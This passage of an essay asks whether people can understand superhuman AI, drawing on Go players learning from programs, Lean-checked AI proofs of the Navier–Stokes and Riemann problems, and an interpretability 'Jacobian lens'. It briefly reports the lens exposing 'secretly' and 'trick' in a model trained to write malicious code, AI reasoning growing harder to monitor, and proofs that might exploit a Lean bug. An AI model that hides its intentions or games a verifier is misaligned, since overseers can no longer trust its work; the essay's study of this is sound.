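Professional Go players have been learning from superhuman programs on a much larger scale. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin et al., 2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves from professional games between 1950 and 2021. For each move, it used a superhuman program to compare the player's chance of winning after that move with the chance after the move the program would have made.

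Human moves improved significantly after superhuman programs appeared. Players also made more moves that nobody had played before in the same situation, and these new moves became more likely to be good. The study suggests that the programs encouraged players to abandon traditional strategies and explore.

A before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, such as better training, but the timing makes the programs a likely explanation. How much the players understood is less clear, because a professional who memorises a program's opening moves will score better on this measure without knowing why the moves work. The result shows that people can use what a superhuman program has found, which requires less than understanding why it works.

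### Proofs that are correct but unread

In mathematics, people used to check a proof by following its reasoning, so verifying a proof usually meant understanding it. Software can now check a proof without anyone following the reasoning. In the programming language Lean, each step of a proof has to follow from earlier ones by fixed rules, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. Programmers have written several kernels independently, and Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a bug in one is unlikely to be in another.

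Lean can confirm only that the code proves the statement written in it, so people still have to check that the statement is the one they meant. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) lists four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard asks about any AI-generated proof: whether the formal statement matches the original problem, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether it exploits a bug in Lean.

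The table shows how four results from the autumn of 2026 compare.

| Result | What software has checked | What people have understood |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes equations with an outside force (OpenAI, September) | A complete Lean proof | Very little by late September |
| 722 manuscripts (OpenAI, October) | Many have Lean proofs, but not all | Largely unassessed at release |
| Navier–Stokes equations without an outside force (Buckmaster and Alpöge, November) | Not everything, because a file of numerical data was missing | The paper is readable but incomplete |
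| Riemann hypothesis (Alpöge and Claude, November) | A complete Lean proof | An outline of the main argument by early December |

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases flow. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a flow that starts out smooth can reach infinite speed in a finite time, which mathematicians call a singularity. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that an internal AI system had proved that it can. About 10,000 AI agents had worked on the problem for 88 hours. Their proof lets an outside force push the fluid, which the official statement of the problem allows.

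According to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), few mathematicians doubted the result, because the Lean code compiled, but they learned little from the 166-page paper. James Maynard of Oxford said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University complained that it doesn't mark which parts are important and which are routine. He thought it could help the field after serious rewriting, so he was objecting to the writing rather than claiming that people couldn't understand the ideas.

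A month later, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showed that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen still thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and that OpenAI thinks its models may have found two different proofs. A mathematician who studies the paper could therefore come to understand a proof that Lean has never checked.

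In October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, sorted into 372 families of related results, from an evaluation in which an unreleased model attempted about 4,000 problems. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that some manuscripts have no Lean proof, and that OpenAI says these could contain mistakes. The Lean proofs also needed more checking. In mid-November Buzzard pointed out that many of them had not yet been through the stricter tests for his last two questions.

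In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland raised a different doubt, about OpenAI's account of how its model found the proofs. OpenAI said nearly every paper came from a single agent answering a single prompt, but it released neither the prompts nor the model. Sutherland advised treating that claim as unverified until others could repeat the work. A proof can be correct even if OpenAI's account of how it was found is wrong.

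### From 17 million lines to six pages

Mathematicians have a formula that estimates how many prime numbers lie below any given number. If the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is true, the error in that estimate is as small as it can be. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. It consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean code, with no conventional paper.

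The organisations behind Lean and its main mathematics library certified the proof the next day, as Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports. Alpöge himself didn't fully understand the proof. He chose the general approach, but Claude then worked out key steps faster than he could follow. He warned that his summary of those parts "might make zero sense", according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*.

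For a few days, this looked like strong evidence for Vinge. A machine had settled the most famous question in mathematics, and nobody, not even the man who had worked with it, could explain the answer. Maynard was 98 or 99% sure that the proof was correct, but said that mathematicians had really wanted to know why the hypothesis was true.

Alpöge said that a written version of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that he later called this figure a joke and that the real one was about 60,000. Alpöge also expected most of the proof to turn out to be unnecessary.

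On 25 November Luke Sernau of Anthropic, working with colleagues and Claude, published a 76,000-line version of the proof. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that this version passed independent computer checks. Someone who read one line a minute for eight hours a day would need about 99 years for the original and a little over five months for the short version.

Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo then explained the main argument in 15 steps. One of its central ideas is to construct mathematical objects that are highly divisible but can't be very large. These requirements conflict. A whole number divisible by a million, for example, must be either zero or at least a million in size. The proof uses this kind of conflict to get the estimates it needs.

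On 2 December, Olga Holtz of the University of California, Berkeley, published a six-page note, *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*. MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) says that the note leaves out the computational detail to show the central mechanism. It had taken mathematicians 12 days to get from 17 million lines that nobody could read to an outline that specialists could discuss.

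This is the best evidence so far for Vinge's critics. The proof was unreadable mainly because Alpöge had released it in a rough state, and like some long proofs, it had a much shorter version. But an outline isn't a full understanding, and by the start of December no independent group had reviewed the whole argument by hand. Claude also did part of the shortening, so people were relying on a machine to explain a machine's work. That isn't a problem if the explanation is accurate, but Lean can check only the shortened proof, not whether an explanation in ordinary language has picked out the ideas that matter.

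The proof may also be easier to understand than a superintelligence's ideas would be, because Claude learned mathematics from human writing. Filippo Nuccio, a number theorist whom Torres cites, said the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. Specialists therefore already knew many of the concepts. AlphaZero is a better test of whether people can understand ideas that a machine developed without them, but chess is a much smaller subject.

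On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford released a 940-page draft proof, written by Alessandro Masullo without AI, of a more general form of the hypothesis. Within about eight hours, readers using AI models had reported problems in it. So mathematicians briefly had a software-verified proof that nobody could read and a readable proof that seemed to contain errors. Fields such as medicine have nothing like Lean, so people there can't certify an answer that nobody can explain and would have to rely much more on understanding it.

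### Concepts without names

People may also need to understand how a system works inside, especially if they can't check its answers. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) argues that people need new words for machines' concepts.

People can learn a concept even when it needs a new word. Chess players use the German word "zugzwang" for a position in which any move makes things worse, and beginners can learn it in a minute from an example. In the AlphaZero study, which Been Kim also worked on, grandmasters learned some of the program's ideas from examples without any names for them. Concepts would be harder to learn if they needed thousands of examples or had no short description in any vocabulary.

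In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic investigated which of a language model's internal representations the model could put into words. These representations are long lists of numbers that encode what the model has worked out so far. A model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer updates the lists.

Gurnee and colleagues measured how a small change in the numbers at one layer would affect the words that the model produced, immediately or later on. They averaged the effect over a thousand different texts. If a change makes the word "halfway" more likely in nearly all of them, it probably represents the idea of being halfway in a form that the model can put into words. If it makes the word more likely in only one text, the average effect is close to zero, and the method ignores it. They call this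 method the Jacobian lens, after the table of derivatives that records such effects. When applied to a model in the middle of a task, it lists a few words that the model is disposed to produce.

In one test, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply. The model only counted, but the lens also showed words such as "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the question nor the answer. In a model that the researchers had trained to write malicious code, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick". The lens is useful for finding reasons that a system doesn't give. Developers also read the reasoning that models write out before answering, but OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning had become harder to monitor.

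The lens cannot find most of the model's representations. When the researchers suppressed the ones it can find, the model could still understand its input and write fluently, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. Much of the model's processing therefore happens without forming anything that it could readily report. The lens also produces mostly noise in about the first third of the layers, and its basic version finds only concepts that correspond to a single token.

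This division resembles Vinge's milder guess of 1998, that a superhuman mind might be unable to explain its own hunches. Today's models can't confirm his guess, because they aren't superhuman in most respects, but they show that such a division can arise in a machine without anyone designing it.

The result doesn't refute Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim either, because the lens looks for existing words and would miss a concept that had no word, or show only the nearest words to it. It shows that people can read some of a model's reasoning, but not how much more they could learn to read. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) describe several rounds of discussion with Anthropic, during which the report changed partly in response to their questions. This is useful scrutiny from outside neuroscientists, but not an independent replication of the experiments.

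### Which results favour Vinge?

The answer depends on which of the five senses of "understand" is meant. The evidence supports Vinge most on predicting actions. Even after their lessons, the grandmasters missed more than half of AlphaZero's moves in the test positions, and Alpöge couldn't keep up with the steps Claude found. But Vinge's critics never claimed that people could predict everything a better mind would do.

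People can predict some effects of AI systems better than others. Anyone can predict that AlphaZero will beat a grandmaster, and mathematicians can rely on a theorem that Lean has checked. People were much worse at predicting which theorems AI would prove. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, gave a 10% chance that another of the seven problems in the same $1 million prize series would be solved by the end of 2026. Such mistakes support Vinge's claim that progress would become harder to foresee, although people can misjudge a date and still understand the machine.

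His critics' case is strongest on whether people can follow the reasons behind a system's results. In chess and in the Riemann proof, people understood more once they had examples or a shorter argument, and nobody has identified an idea in either that people can't learn. The evidence is divided on whether people understand the systems' general design. Engineers know how they built and trained these networks, but they can't say what most of the numbers inside them represent. None of the experiments shows what it is like to be such a system, if it is like anything, and Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether language models have experiences.

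Speed may be a bigger problem than the difficulty of any single idea. OpenAI said that its October results took an average of about three hours of computing each, measured against its ChatGPT Pro service. If each of the 372 families took a specialist a month to understand, the whole release would take one person 31 years. Mathematicians could divide the work, but if a model produced as much every month, 372 specialists would have to work full-time to keep up. With fewer specialists, people might understand only a shrinking share of what the machines had found, even if they understood every result they studied.
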